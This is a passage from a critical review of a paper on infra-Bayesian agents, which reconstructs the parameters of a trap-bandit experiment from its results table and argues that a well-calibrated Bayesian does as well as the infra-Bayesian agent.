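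Aryal and colleagues add that the same approach finds the best policy in other problems with predictors, including Death in Damascus, where the agent wants to be in the city the predictor doesn't expect. Some of these problems require a random policy. The program can find one because its predictor reads the agent's probabilities but not the outcome of the random choice. The 2020 theory did not use this kind of private randomness.

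### The trap bandit

The most informative test is in an appendix. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is also either safe or risky. In a risky world, the better arm is a trap that sometimes gives a reward of −1,000.

All the agents have an ordinary prior over which arm is better. The Bayesian agents also have a prior probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether it is. "Greedy" agents choose the arm with the highest value. Thompson sampling agents draw a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act as if it were true.

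| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.045 | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 99% | 0.045 | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.645 | 624 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 99% | 0.080 | 38.4 | 115.2 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 0.645 | 580.8 | 950.4 |
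| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 7.6 |

The text of the paper gives neither the number of rounds nor the chance of a catastrophe, but both can be worked out from the table. Four of the five medians in mostly risky worlds are whole multiples of 9.6, which suggests that each pull of the trap adds 9.6 to the regret. (The fifth, 580.8, is 60.5 times 9.6, which also fits, because the median of an even number of runs can fall halfway between two of them.) If the chance of a catastrophe is c, the trap is worth 0.7 − 1,000c on average and the other arm is worth 0.3. The difference is 1,000c − 0.4, which equals 9.6 if c is 1 percent. The largest regret, 960, would then come from 100 pulls of the trap. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to the regret, and the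 largest regret there is 40, which also fits 100 rounds.

The Bayesian agent fails because, given these numbers, a prior of 1 percent leads it to pull the trap until a catastrophe reveals its mistake. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, close to the 64.5 percent in the table. The paper counts expected regret, so regret is highest in the runs where no catastrophe happens and the agent never learns to stop.

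They also show how cautious the infra-Bayesian agent is. On any pull, a risky world is at best as good as a safe one, so Murphy always picks the risky world. The agent therefore acts like a Bayesian who is certain of the danger. It learns from the rewards which arm is better and then avoids that arm. This is why its results match those of the greedy Bayesian with a 99 percent prior.

In a safe world, the agent does almost as badly as possible. Its median regret is 39.6 out of a maximum of 40, which means that it pulled the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100.

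### How wrong the prior has to be

A Bayesian agent can avoid the trap by assigning even a small probability to a risky world. If that probability is r, the better arm is worth 0.7 − 10r, which is less than 0.3 when r is above 4 percent. The agent doesn't have to know which arm is better. An arm with probability s of being the better one is worth 0.3 + s(0.4 − 10r), so when r is above 4 percent, the agent prefers the arm with the lower s.

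The Bayesian agent that did badly therefore had a prior of 1 percent in a world where the true figure is 99 percent. Aryal and colleagues describe this prior as severely misspecified and report no priors in between. A Bayesian who started at 50 percent would avoid the trap much as the infra-Bayesian agent does. So would one who started at 10 percent, in nearly every run, because pulling the better arm without a catastrophe is only weak evidence of safety.

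In mostly safe worlds, the Bayesian with a prior of 1 percent does better even if we count the catastrophes. Always pulling the better arm earns about 0.99 × 70 − 0.01 × 930 = 60 over 100 rounds, and always pulling the worse one earns 30. These figures ignore the few rounds that either agent needs to learn which arm is better.

The infra-Bayesian agent has this problem because the test pools the safe and risky worlds without weights. That is also the only reason a bad prior about risk can't mislead it. The same software could give the agent a prior over two hypotheses, "the world is safe" and "the world may be safe or risky". If the second hypothesis had weight w, the better arm would be worth 0.7 − 10w, and the agent would avoid it only if w was above 4 percent. But someone would have to choose w, and a value of 1 percent would lead to the same catastrophes as before.

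### Whether the agent outperforms

The title claims that infra-Bayesian agents "Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness". The trap bandit supports this only in comparison with a Bayesian whose prior badly underestimates the danger, not with classical agents in general. A Bayesian with a suitable prior does as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in risky worlds and much better in safe ones. Aryal and colleagues include the mostly safe worlds to show the downside of the infra-Bayesian agent's caution.

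Aryal and colleagues also compare their agent only with Bayesian learners. Robust reinforcement learning already has methods that plan for the worst model in a set. They discuss these methods and explain that their own a-measures and update rule are different, but they don't test an agent that uses robust methods. For the arms with unknown odds, such an agent would presumably make the same choice as theirs, because the problem requires only probability intervals and planning for the worst case.

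They list linearly growing regret as one limit. An agent that always pulls arm 2 when the arms' true reward probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 accumulates a regret of 30 after 100 rounds and 300 after 1,000. This doesn't contradict the square-root theorems, which measure regret against what the agent could have guaranteed. An agent that knows only the two ranges can't guarantee more than 0.4 per round, so always pulling arm 2 produces no regret by that standard.

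None of the tests requires the update rule that distinguishes infra-Bayesianism from older work on sets of probabilities. The Bayesian check has only one a-measure, and the agent has nothing to learn about the two arms or Newcomb's problem. In the trap bandit, an agent that applied Bayes' rule separately to the safe and risky worlds and then assumed the worst would also learn which arm was better and avoid it. A calculation with the reconstructed numbers gives this simpler agent a median of one pull of the better arm, which matches the published medians of 9.6 and 39.6.

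The program is nevertheless a good way to learn how the parts of infra-Bayesianism fit together. The update needs a reward function as an input, so users can't treat it as a rule about evidence alone, as readers of a prose summary might. Users can also change a weight or replace one kind of mixture with the other and see the effect. The published code, in the Project Newcomb repository, is restricted to small sets of hypotheses and to a-measures without negative amounts.

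Aryal and colleagues say some follow-up work is already under way, and they particularly want to extend the program to decisions with several steps. The 2020 coin example would be a good test of the extended program, because separate updating leaves a tie there that the infra-Bayesian update avoids.
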